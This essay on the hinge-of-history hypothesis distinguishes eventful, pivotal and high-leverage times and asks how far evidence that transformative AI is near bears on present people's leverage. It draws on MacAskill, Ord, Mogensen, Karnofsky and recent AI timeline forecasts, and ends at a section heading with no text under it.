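# An eventful era versus an era of high leverage for the people living in it

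## The claim that we live at the hinge of history

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. The phrase comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Most of those who debate it hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. Many of them think the best reason to believe the hypothesis is the prospect of transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

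Longtermism starts from the number of people who may live in the future. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, and MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, estimates that even one billion people per century would mean 10,000 trillion people still to come. His estimate rises to a trillion trillion if people settle a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way. Someone who cares about those people as much as about the living, and thinks present actions can foreseeably affect them, will conclude that most of what is at stake in a choice is in the far future. The strong version of longtermism, which Mogensen (2022) quotes from Hilary Greaves and MacAskill in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, is that "far future effects are the most important determinant of the value of our options".

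Longtermism does not imply that the present is especially influential. A longtermist could think that the best chances to shape the future came when the world religions were forming, or will come when people first settle other solar systems. In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill remarked that many longtermists he knew nevertheless gave the hinge hypothesis a probability above 30%, and he found it odd that two such different claims went together so often.

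Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote "We live during the hinge of history", citing the speed of change over two centuries of scientific discovery, which would soon let people transform their successors as well as their surroundings. He thought that if people acted wisely in the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill notes that Parfit asserts this in his books without arguing for it. Parfit did give one argument in a 2015 talk, that an asteroid, among other things, could kill everyone while everyone lives on one planet, so the danger should fall once people have spread out.

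### Two pictures of a decisive period

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that might motivate Parfit's claim. He calls one the Time of Perils, after a phrase by the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity entered a dangerous period when it invented nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens will soon add to the danger. Within a few centuries, people will either become wise enough to control these technologies or live on enough planets that no single disaster can kill them all.

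This view requires more than a high risk of extinction today. If the risk will be higher still in 300 years, the people of that time have the more important job. If it stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and the longtermist reason for lowering the risk mostly disappears. People today must also be able to lower the risk. MacAskill says a high risk that nobody could reduce would interest historians but would not help anyone decide what to do.

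The other worldview is Value Lock-In, in which somebody soon invents a technology that lets the people (or machines) of that time keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates it with Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. They expect an AI that can improve its own intelligence, with each improvement making it better at the next, so that within days or weeks it might surpass all of humanity combined. Its goals would then determine what happens to every resource within reach, unless people had managed to control it and align it with their values, in which case their preferences would. In the 2019 post MacAskill credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on these questions, with a more general version, in which the decisive technology is any that can engineer the next generation's motives, whether through AI, genetics or some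 advanced form of brainwashing.

### Spending now or investing

The question matters in practice to anyone with money or working time to give. Suppose a longtermist philanthropist can fund something today or invest the money and pass it on to younger people with the same values, who do the same. At a real return of 5% a year, the sum grows about 17,000 times in 200 years. As Harris notes in *Summary*, a short guide to MacAskill's chapter, one dollar invested now would then buy what $17,000 buys today. If returns run one percentage point ahead of world economic growth, the investment's share of the world economy is seven times larger after two centuries. A 200-year delay loses almost nothing in a future of billions of years. MacAskill also counts recruitment as investment, since time spent bringing in more altruists adds to what later people can do.

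Waiting to spend therefore looks like the default, and the best reason to spend now would be that current opportunities are far better than future ones. MacAskill defines influence at a given time as the expected good a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly then. Parfit's claim covered the next few centuries, but a hinge 100 years away gives a donor a reason to save, just as one 1,000 years away would. MacAskill therefore narrows the claim to people alive today.

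The calculation assumes the money has 200 years to compound. If lock-in is 20 years away, money invested at 5% will not quite triple by then, and afterwards it may buy no influence at all. The case for patience is therefore weakest if the Value Lock-In view is true, which is one reason the probability of that view matters so much.

### The low prior and the evidence it demands

MacAskill's best-known argument against the hypothesis concerns its prior, the probability one should give it before looking at any particular evidence. He relies on what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption: people should reason as if chance had picked them from everyone who ever lives. Scotland has 5.4 million inhabitants, so a Scot who knows nothing else should put the chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. By the same rule, if a trillion trillion people are to come,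 the chance of being among the million most influential is

10^6 / 10^24 = 1 in 10^18,

about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row from well-shuffled packs. With only a hundred trillion people to come the chance is 1 in 100 million.

Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet a person who sees the cards laid out rightly believes that they are in that order. MacAskill objects that the hinge claim is like finding the pack in perfect sequence, which would make any sensible person doubt that it had been shuffled properly. The hinge claim should likewise make people doubt their own reasoning. They notice the events of their own day and cannot see those of the future, and those who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to find their own time critical. MacAskill cites Li Si, a Qin dynasty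 philosopher, who urged his ruler to conquer the feudal lords because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Moving from a prior of 1 in 100 million (odds of 1 to 99,999,999) to a probability of 1 in 10 (odds of 1 to 9) therefore requires a factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. A footnote in his chapter defines the factor as the odds after the evidence, but his figure only works if the factor is a ratio of likelihoods. He notes that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 yields a factor of around 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive.

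The 2019 post estimates how strong the evidence for a hinge might be. Suppose people at the hinge would be certain to see signs of it, and that one century in a hundred offers equally convincing signs to people who are not at the hinge. The second figure seems modest given the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. On these assumptions the Bayes factor is 1 / 0.01 = 100, and a prior of 1 in 100 million rises to 1 in a million. For a factor of 10 million, such false alarms could occur in at most one century in 10 million. Informal arguments about future technology can hardly meet that standard, so MacAskill's prior more or less rules out the claim that we live at the hinge.

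His critics have mostly disputed the prior. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, argued in the comments under the 2019 post that early centuries deserve more weight than late ones because lock-in or extinction can happen only once. If every period carries the same unknown chance of such an event, and *n* periods have passed without one, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(*n*+2) for the next period. Ord measures time in lives. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of history, and the rule gives it a roughly 5% chance of such an event, or 2.5% on a variant he prefers.

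MacAskill objected that the result depends on when one starts the clock, and that by this rule the first human would have had even odds of being the strongest person ever. Ord replied that he would apply the rule only to events that exclude later ones, and that a uniform prior proves too much, since it implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century. Ord's objection to the uniform prior seems fair. But as MacAskill noted, the two were assigning probabilities to different things. Ord's 5% is the chance that a pivotal event happens, and MacAskill wrote that a lock-in event could be likely this century even if people alive now can do nothing about it.

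Mogensen, then at the same Oxford institute as MacAskill, objects to how MacAskill sets up the claim. MacAskill's hypothesis assumes a vast future population, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction, because they would know that extinction will not happen soon. Mogensen proposes requiring only that the *expected* population be astronomical. The prior is then the average of 1/*N* over the possible population sizes *N* (counted in millions), which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average *N*. With a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's lowest figure.

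The mathematics is right, but almost all of the added probability comes from futures in which everybody dies soon. MacAskill had already answered a similar argument in a March 2020 note on his post. He argued that people who hold either worldview also need the claim about a vast future, because they think one will probably follow if the present generation acts wisely, and that the low prior still applies to that claim.

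In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead lists features that set this century apart even without considering AI. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. If a stable galaxy-wide civilisation begins at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering most for its launch. He concedes that this is around 100 times lower than his own estimate of 15% to 30% for this century.

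The figures are easier to compare side by side. The last column is simple arithmetic from each prior.

| Whose prior | What it is the probability of | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a trillion trillion people to come | being among the million most influential people | 1 in 10^18 | about 10^17 |
| MacAskill, a hundred trillion to come | the same | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
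| Mogensen, 10% chance that this generation is the last | being among the million most influential people still to come | 1 in 77,000 | about 8,600 |
| Karnofsky | this being the most important century | 1 in 1,000 | about 110 |
| Ord | a pivotal event first happening in the coming century | 5% | about 2 |

The bar drops by many orders of magnitude from top to bottom, partly because the claim changes. In the upper three rows the prior is about what particular people can do, and in the lower two it is about what happens in a period.

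### Transformative AI as the evidence

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change in civilisation at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, an AI could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, by doing, at a similar cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or by driving the transition directly, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might. Because the definition depends on an AI's effects, a system can qualify without matching humans at every task. Artificial general intelligence, by contrast, could do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence would greatly exceed humans in nearly everything.

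The term "transformative AI" is still loosely defined. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found four existing definitions, all somewhat ambiguous. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encounter Karnofsky's definition misunderstand it. Here the term means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

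Transformative AI provides most of the case against the low prior because it could set the present apart from the next few centuries as well as from the distant future. MacAskill thinks the strongest general argument for the hinge is fast economic growth, which cannot last. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the world would have 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. A time of rapid invention is also more likely to produce whichever technology turns out to be critical. But growth could stay fast for centuries, so this argument favours the people of 2300 about as much as those alive now, whereas an AI transition within a few decades would favour those alive now. AI also matters to both worldviews, since it is the standard example of a lock-in technology, and MacAskill reports that Ord put existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of that from misaligned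 AI.

MacAskill has become less sceptical. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He explained that detailed reasoning about trends had done better than assuming business as usual, on the coronavirus and solar power as well as AI. He also said that AI's growth from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which happens only once, makes the next five or ten years "a special time".

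All of this is evidence about how much will happen and how soon, and Karnofsky's estimate is about the same things. He puts the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds. If it arrives, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon cease to be the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation that lasts billions of years. Multiplying these figures gives about 17%, but none of them is the probability that anyone can change the outcome. On his blog, Cold Takes, he writes that if AI speeds history up again, "the next few decades could be the most eventful of all".

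Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes the probability that advanced AI arrives by a given date from how much good an effort can be expected to do if it does. Evidence that transformative AI is near bears on that probability. Whether it is also evidence that people now can influence what happens is a further question.

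## Eventful, pivotal and high-leverage times told apart

An era is eventful if the world changes a great deal during it, whoever or whatever causes the change. An Englishman of 1780 lived at the start of such an era, whether or not he could influence it. A time is pivotal if what people do then, knowingly or not, could greatly change the long-run future. A time has high leverage if one more unit of money or work, spent directly then, does a lot of expected good. High leverage over the long-run future more or less requires a pivotal time, since nobody can expect to do much good for that future through acts that could not change it much. But a time can be pivotal without giving anyone leverage, and an eventful era may be neither pivotal nor high-leverage.

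Karnofsky's phrase "the most important century" covers more than one of these ideas. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* he describes an eventful era, a century in which civilisation either ends or changes so much that humans as we know them disappear or become a very small part of the population. In *The Most Important Century*, which introduces his series of posts, he adds that the transition could go in many different ways and that "we have a chance to affect that". This is a claim about what people can do, and it needs its own evidence. *Why this isn't the most important century*, a reply to the series, argues that past choices never fix a path, because people can always abandon the one they seem to be on. Even if that is true, it shows only that some act could change the outcome. It leaves open whether anyone can find that act and what they would have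 to give up to carry it out.

In the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill said he had run two ideas together in his post and would separate them if he wrote it again. One is the moment that settles most of the uncertainty about how the future will go, and the other is the moment when a longtermist's marginal resources do the most good. Wiblin gave an example that fits the first idea but not the second. If a random number generator is going to determine the future and nobody can stop it, the day it runs settles everything, but an extra person on that day makes no difference. The day is not pivotal either, because no human act affects the result.

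### What MacAskill means by influence

MacAskill measures a time's influence by the expected good from spending a unit of resources directly at that time. He first framed this as a comparison in the 2019 post. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living in the first than to one living in the second, given that the recipient must spend it on direct work. Because money is hard to compare across millennia, he suggested in a footnote using a megajoule of stored, usable energy as the unit, such as grain in the past, oil today and perhaps antimatter in the future. He has called this quantity influentialness and hinginess, and in the interview he suggested "leverage" as a less goofy word.

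His definition has four features that he thinks are easy to miss.

Leverage depends on what a person could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone who in 1910 knew what Hitler would later do, could have discouraged him from entering politics, and chose not to. That person was highly influential in this sense but did not change the course of history.

A person's influence also depends on what they know or are in a position to know. A hunter-gatherer might have had the chance to shape the entire future of the human race but no way to discover it. MacAskill calls that time pivotal but not influential. Similarly, people today might lack influence because there are no unusually good opportunities, or because they do not understand enough to use the ones there are. People in the future might have more influence even with worse opportunities, if their scientific and moral knowledge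 is better.

Expected good is calculated using the probabilities of whoever is making the comparison. Suppose a unit of resources is worth 1 if used correctly and nothing otherwise. A donor thinks she has a 60% chance of choosing the right use and some later person has an 80% chance. Passing the resources on gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so she should accept a loss of up to 0.2 to do it. The same method works when the opportunities may change. If her best option is worth 1, and the later person's is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, the later person's expected value is 1.25 and she should pass the resources on. If the chance of 2 is only 10%, the expected value is 0.65 and she should spend them herself. MacAskill admits that it is somewhat cold-hearted to think of future people as machines for converting resources into good outcomes.

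Finally, the definition excludes investment. If investments reliably grow, an earlier generation can always do more good than a later one by investing its money and passing on a larger sum, so counting investment would not help anyone decide between spending and saving. When MacAskill says that people in 1600 were less influential than people now, he means only that they could do less good by spending directly, even if a legacy from 1600 could have done more.

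### Leverage as a product

A little algebra makes it easier to see what leverage depends on. Suppose a period can end in a better or a worse lasting outcome. Let *G* be the difference in value between the two, and *p* the probability of the better one. The expected value of the future is then the value of the worse outcome plus *p* × *G*. If a small amount of extra resources, Δ*r*, raises the probability by Δ*p*, the expected value rises by *G* × Δ*p*. Leverage is that gain per unit of resources:

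leverage = *G* × (Δ*p*/Δ*r*).

The ratio Δ*p*/Δ*r* is tractability, or how much a unit of effort changes the probability of the better outcome. With more than two outcomes, one multiplies the value of each by the change in its probability and adds the results. Δ*p* can also be negative. MacAskill warns that if people today are mistaken enough about morality, their best-intended efforts could do harm.

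The formula doesn't include the amount of change in an era. Change is the difference between the world before and the world after, while *G* is the difference between two possible worlds after. If a new technology remakes every job and every city in nearly the same way whoever is in charge, the change is enormous but *G* is close to zero. *G* is also small if the worse outcome corrects itself within a few decades, because only the lasting part of the difference counts.

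Here is an invented example. In an eventful era, *G* is 1,000 and one unit of resources raises *p* by 10^-9. In a quiet era, *G* is only 10, but one unit raises *p* by 10^-6. Then

eventful era: 1,000 × 10^-9 = 10^-6

quiet era: 10 × 10^-6 = 10^-5.

The quiet era has ten times the leverage, although a hundred times more is at stake in the eventful one. A unit of effort in the eventful era would have to shift *p* by 10^-8, ten times as much as it does, for the two eras to have equal leverage.

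Change can still affect leverage indirectly. Rapid invention may bring critical technologies, which would raise *G*, but MacAskill also gives a reason to expect rapid change to lower leverage. Very long-term projects are easier to plan and fund when the world is stable. Most people care mainly about their own time, so in stable times they neglect such projects, and longtermists can find good ones cheaply. When technology changes fast, nobody can foresee enough to plan that far ahead, and Δ*p* falls. This worry seems much weaker for someone trying to influence an event ten years away than for someone founding an institution meant to last 500 years.

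### Cases that separate the notions

Most of the following cases are MacAskill's. The election is an ordinary example of high stakes and a safe result.

| Case | Eventful? | Pivotal? | High leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer who could shape all later history but cannot know it | No | Yes | No |
| Person in 1910 who knows Hitler's future and could keep him out of politics | Only if the era runs on to the war | Yes | Yes, for that person |
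| Extinction risk that nobody can reduce | Yes, if the disaster happens | No | No |
| Farmer with no access to the opportunities of the time | Possibly | Yes | Not for the farmer |
| Landslide election with high stakes | Possibly | Yes, for the voters together | Not for a single voter |

Ignorance removes the hunter-gatherer's leverage. Suppose that one of the million ways he could spend a day would raise *p* by 0.1 and the rest would do nothing. If he cannot tell them apart, a day of his work raises *p* by an expected 10^-7. Someone who knew which one to pick would raise it by a million times as much. MacAskill gives a more realistic example in the 2019 post. Hunter-gatherers could do more than people today to speed up technological progress, but they could not have known that innovation was a good way to benefit the far future. Nobody before the 17th century had the concept of expected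 value.

MacAskill's 1910 case depends heavily on the knowledge it assumes. A conversation might take an hour, so Δ*r* is tiny and Δ*p* could be large. The people who actually knew Hitler in 1910 had the same opportunity to talk to him but no reason to think it mattered, so their leverage was low even though the time was just as pivotal. The case also shows why leverage is hard to study historically, since someone who had a great deal of it and did not use it may leave no trace in the record.

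The extinction risk that nobody can reduce gives no leverage, because Δ*p* is zero even though *G* is vast. This would be true even if the risk were 50%. A 1% risk that a unit of effort lowers by a millionth of itself gives a leverage of *G* × 10^-8, which may be a great deal if *G* is the whole future of humanity. A donor therefore needs to know how much a unit of effort would reduce a danger, as well as how large the danger is.

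MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic who may live at the most influential time in history but cannot reach any of the opportunities that make it so. How influential the time is therefore does not matter for the farmer. In response, MacAskill attributes influence to a person at a particular time, which lets one ask who should have the resources as well as when to use them.

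The election differs from the irreducible risk because people do determine the result. Suppose ten million people vote and one candidate wins by two million. Neither one more vote nor a campaign that won over 10,000 people would have changed the result. To reverse it, a million and one voters would have had to switch. Before polling day nobody knows the exact margin, so each vote has some tiny chance of being decisive. That chance is far larger in a race that the polls show to be even than in a likely landslide, though *G* may be the same in both.

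### One person, a movement and a generation

In the landslide election, the electorate has complete control of the outcome, but a single voter has almost none. Similarly, the claim that "we" can affect the transition to transformative AI could be about people collectively or about each person individually. A generation's leverage is what its members could achieve together if they coordinated. This can be far more than the sum of what each could achieve alone, so a generation's high leverage doesn't imply that any one member has much.

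Individuals can also have more influence in a period that matters less overall. MacAskill's 2019 definition is about how much influence a person can have, which he contrasts with how much influence occurs in a period. He writes that the 20th century may have been a bigger deal than the 17th, but a longtermist might have had more direct impact in the 17th because about a fifth as many people were alive then. If the 20th century mattered three times as much in total and had five times as many people, the average person in the 17th century had 5/3 times as much influence as the average person in the 20th.

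A generation's average leverage can hide how unequally its members share it. C. S. Lewis, in a passage from *The Abolition of Man* that MacAskill quotes in a footnote, imagined one dominant age that gains the power to make its descendants whatever it pleases. He expected a few hundred people in that age to hold this power and rule over billions. That generation would have more leverage than any other in history, although almost none of its members would have any.

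A movement with a budget falls between the single person and the generation, and for a movement it matters how quickly returns diminish. MacAskill uses a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good done at a time depends on the amount of philanthropic resources that go in, how fast their returns fall, and a scale factor for the quality of the opportunities. Trammell gives the returns the isoelastic form that is standard in economics:

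good done = *s* × *x*^(1−η) / (1−η),

where *x* is the amount spent, *s* the scale factor, and η (which is not 1 in this version) sets how fast the returns fall. The next unit then does *s* × *x*^−η of good. MacAskill identifies influentialness with *s*. But suppose one period has a scale factor ten times higher than another and already attracts a hundred times the money. With η = 0.5, the next unit there does 10 × 100^−0.5 = 1 times as much good, which is no more than in the other period. So a movement deciding how to spread its spending over time needs *s* and η, whereas a single donor, who adds very little to the total, can go by what the next unit does. The formula with *G* and Δ*p* describes the next unit, and a crowded field lowers it by lowering Δ*p*.

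The three levels connect if one person or a movement can get the others to act too, for instance through a law or by persuading enough voters. An argument that humanity could choose a better outcome gives a particular person guidance only if such a route exists.

### Which of Mogensen's ambiguities remain

In his reply to MacAskill, Mogensen disputes the prior and also argues that the definition of influence is unclear in ways that affect the conclusion. He asks how later people could be more influential than earlier ones, since causes run forward in time and earlier people shape the opportunities, abilities and goals of later ones. He answers that they can be only on a technical definition like MacAskill's, which counts much of what past people achieve through their successors as investment, so a lot depends on how influence is defined.

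One ambiguity is whose beliefs matter. MacAskill says the probabilities are our own, yet he also says that people in 1600 had little influence because they knew so little. Mogensen points out that, judged by our probabilities, their ignorance limited only their knowledge of how much good they could do in expectation, not the amount itself. Mistaken moral views raise a similar difficulty, since they make a person less likely to choose the best act but don't change that act's value. Mogensen suggests asking how much good past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good, an idea he credits to a referee and Ben Eggleston. We would use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and ours to judge how good that choice was. A European of 1600 who tried to do the most good might have paid for the suppression of heretics, which we would judge harmful.

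This repair works, and MacAskill's arithmetic about passing on resources already has the same structure, since the 80% is the donor's estimate of how often someone else will choose well. The repair also matches the difference between a pivotal time, which depends on which acts were available, and a high-leverage one, which depends on what people would have picked. Mogensen notes that people who wanted to do the most good might have chosen to invest, so one has to imagine them wanting to do the most good specifically by direct spending. He finds that goal unnatural but does not think it is a reason to reject the definition.

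The line between spending and investing is harder to draw. MacAskill treats time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he lists shaping the lasting values of an age, for example through religious institutions, as a possible exception to the claim that people in 1600 had poor opportunities for direct influence. Mogensen grants that this is not strictly a contradiction, because people can be convinced that judicial torture is wrong without becoming impartial altruists, but he wonders why anyone would draw the line there. It is also unclear whether spending money on recruitment, instead of time, counts as investment, or whether making existing altruists more powerful does. The natural rule is that investing means using resources for a distant benefit. Longtermists cannot adopt it, because all their efforts to shape the far future would then count as investment, leaving no choice between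 spending and investing.

The formula does not solve this, since somebody still has to decide which spending is direct. A person choosing what to do today can avoid the difficulty by estimating the expected good of each option, such as funding a project, recruiting or saving, without classifying any of them. But ranking 1600 against the present requires deciding which later effects to credit to the people of 1600.

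The other ambiguity Mogensen identifies is between a level and a difference. MacAskill might call one time more influential than another because direct spending does more good then, or because its advantage over investing is larger then. His argument that influence has risen through history, and will probably go on rising, seems to use the level, but a donor choosing between spending and saving needs to know the difference. Mogensen imagines that investing has always done exactly as much good as direct spending. With invented figures, each might have done 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 units in 1920 and 100 units now. The level would have risen a hundredfold, but today's donor would still have no reason to prefer saving.

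Those figures are harder to reconcile than they look. Invested money does good only when somebody spends it. A unit invested in 1600 and spent in 1920 would have done 10 units of good if the fund had merely kept its value. For it to have done only 1, at least nine-tenths of the money must have been lost, on average. Wars and confiscations make that possible over three centuries. But if a donor can expect to preserve the capital, rising leverage is a reason to save, and the level and the difference lead to the same choice. The ambiguity remains because the formula gives only the level. A high value means that effort now does a lot of good, but deciding whether to wait also requires an estimate of what the same resources would do later.

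Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, are more pessimistic about the whole concept. They tested six definitions of the hinge from philosophers, futurists and activists, plus a new decision-theoretic one of their own, on whether each centres human agency, bears on decisions and has implications for resources. None fully met all three criteria. They conclude that strong action can be justified without identifying the present as the most critical moment in history, and that looking at specific risks and decisions is more productive.

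That advice suits leverage quite well. A person can estimate *G* and Δ*p* for a particular risk without deciding whether this century outranks every other. But a donor who could save the money instead still has to compare the present with later times, which is a smaller version of MacAskill's question. He accepts that, for deciding how to act, the only times that matter are those to which people can pass resources, perhaps the next 1,000 years.

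## What evidence that transformative AI is near shows about present leverage

People who expect transformative AI soon often conclude that those alive now have unusual leverage over the long-run future. In full, the argument has six premises:

1. Transformative AI is near.
2. It will shape the long-run future.
3. The transition could go in more than one way.
4. What people do now affects which way it goes.
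5. People now can tell which way is better and what would bring it about.
6. Later people could not do the job as well.

Leverage is *G* × (Δ*p*/Δ*r*). Premises 2 and 3 are about *G*, the difference in value between the possible outcomes. Premises 4 and 5 are about how much a unit of effort changes *p*, and in which direction. Premise 6 is about how using the resources now compares with saving them for someone else to use. The date when transformative AI arrives isn't in the formula, so premise 1 can raise leverage only through its effect on the other five.

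Any of the six premises can be false while the others are true. If people could go on correcting the first powerful AI systems for decades, premise 6 would be false, because people in 2050 could use better knowledge to fix the mistakes of 2030. Premise 5 would be false if there were two rival plans for making AI safe and nobody could tell which was more dangerous. A donor who funded one of them might then do harm as easily as good.

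### The evidence on timing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the latest models can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models do worse on work that calls for judgement. METR had them design new tests of AI, and its staff thought none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. From August to October 2026 METR had access to internal data at Anthropic, which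 makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the use of AI in research accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He points to internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, which grew far more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts implied.

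Forecasts have moved quickly and still differ by decades. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) described their forecasts as slightly shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress by a substantial amount. By this they mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives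 a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. It also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. The milestones differ, and the last two estimates are older than METR's November reports, which explains part of the gap. But Naam and the AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, wrote in the same month and still disagree.

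### Which premises the timing evidence supports

This evidence bears directly on premise 1, because it makes the arrival of transformative AI within a few years a serious possibility, even after allowing for Naam's objection. It also gives premise 2 some support, because if AI does research much faster than people can, several powerful technologies may arrive within a short period, and any of them might allow lock-in. But the effects of a great change can also wear off or spread evenly, and a chart of task lengths cannot show whether this change will last.

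The timing evidence shows almost nothing about premise 3, because METR's curve would rise just as steeply if every choice open to people led to the same outcome.

Premise 4 is more complicated. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress much, which presupposes that some people could delay the transition. This doesn't mean that ordinary people could delay it, and competition between developers may prevent even the companies from doing so. An early date also leaves less time to do anything else to influence the outcome. Zvi writes that he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. If he is right, the evidence that makes premise 1 more likely makes premise 4 less likely, except for people who could delay the transition.

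METR's results on judgement matter for premise 5. Its researchers also had models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. Deciding which future is better, or whether a proposed safeguard would work, takes the same kind of judgement, so AI might speed up research before it can help much with the resulting decisions. The gap in judgement could also close quickly, since METR has only just begun to measure it.

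Evidence that transformative AI is near supports premise 6 more than any other premise except premise 1. If the transition comes in 2028, today's schoolchildren will not have started work in time to do better than their parents before it. But this stops later people from doing better only on decisions that the transition closes. They may still do better on those that stay open, and how many stay open is part of the wider question of when influence peaks.

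### The ceiling on what timing can show

Bayes' rule puts a limit on how far the timing evidence can raise the probability of high leverage. Write "near" for the claim that transformative AI is near, and "high" and "low" for high and low leverage now. The Bayes factor for learning that AI is near is

P(near | high) / P(near | low).

P(near | high) is at most 1, so the odds of high leverage can rise by at most a factor of 1/P(near | low).

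Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI would be near with probability 0.9 if people now had high leverage and 0.3 if they did not. Learning that it is near would then multiply the odds of high leverage by 0.9/0.3 = 3. A 1% credence in high leverage, or odds of 1 to 99, would become odds of 3 to 99, just under 3%. Raising the 0.9 to 1 would increase the result only to 3.3%. Moving from 1% to 50% would take a factor of 99, which is possible only if the probability that transformative AI is near, given low leverage, is about 1% or less.

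The important number is P(near | low), the probability that transformative AI would be near even if people now could do little about it. Leverage could be low because the outcome is already settled, because competition leaves no room to act, because nobody knows what to do, or because later people will be better placed to act. In all of these cases, companies would still be building more capable AI. Leverage could also be low because the present is a quiet time, in which case near arrival would be surprising. Evidence of nearness therefore counts strongly against a quiet present but hardly at all against an eventful one in which people have little influence. Someone who mainly doubted that anything big was about to happen should raise their estimate of present leverage considerably, but someone who already expected a big change and doubted that anyone could steer it should barely change theirs.

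Evidence about timing can also raise the probability of high leverage only so far. On the same invented figures, that probability is 2.9% if AI is near and 0.14% if it is not. Someone who is half sure that AI is near should therefore put it at 1.5%, and someone who is 90% sure should put it at 2.7%. Another year of rising curves could raise either estimate to 2.9% at most. Going higher would take evidence about something else, such as whether earlier efforts to change how companies build AI have worked.

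Evidence that the transition is near can raise the odds of high leverage much more for someone who starts from MacAskill's very low prior, because he compares us with everyone who will ever live, and nearly all of them live nowhere near the transition. If 100 trillion people will ever live, and 10 billion of them live in the decades just before the transition, then P(near | low) is about 10^10/10^14, or 1 in 10,000, and nearness can multiply the odds by at most 10,000. A prior of 1 in 100 million for being among the million most influential people then becomes at most 1 in 10,000.

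Even that huge update leaves a small probability. It amounts to assuming that the million most influential people all live just before the transition, which gives a random person among the 10 billion a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. That assumption includes premises 2 to 6, none of which came from the timing evidence. To justify a higher probability, a person would have to know something about herself, such as that she advises a government on AI or runs safety tests at a company about to release a model.

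### Fast progress as a reason to expect influence

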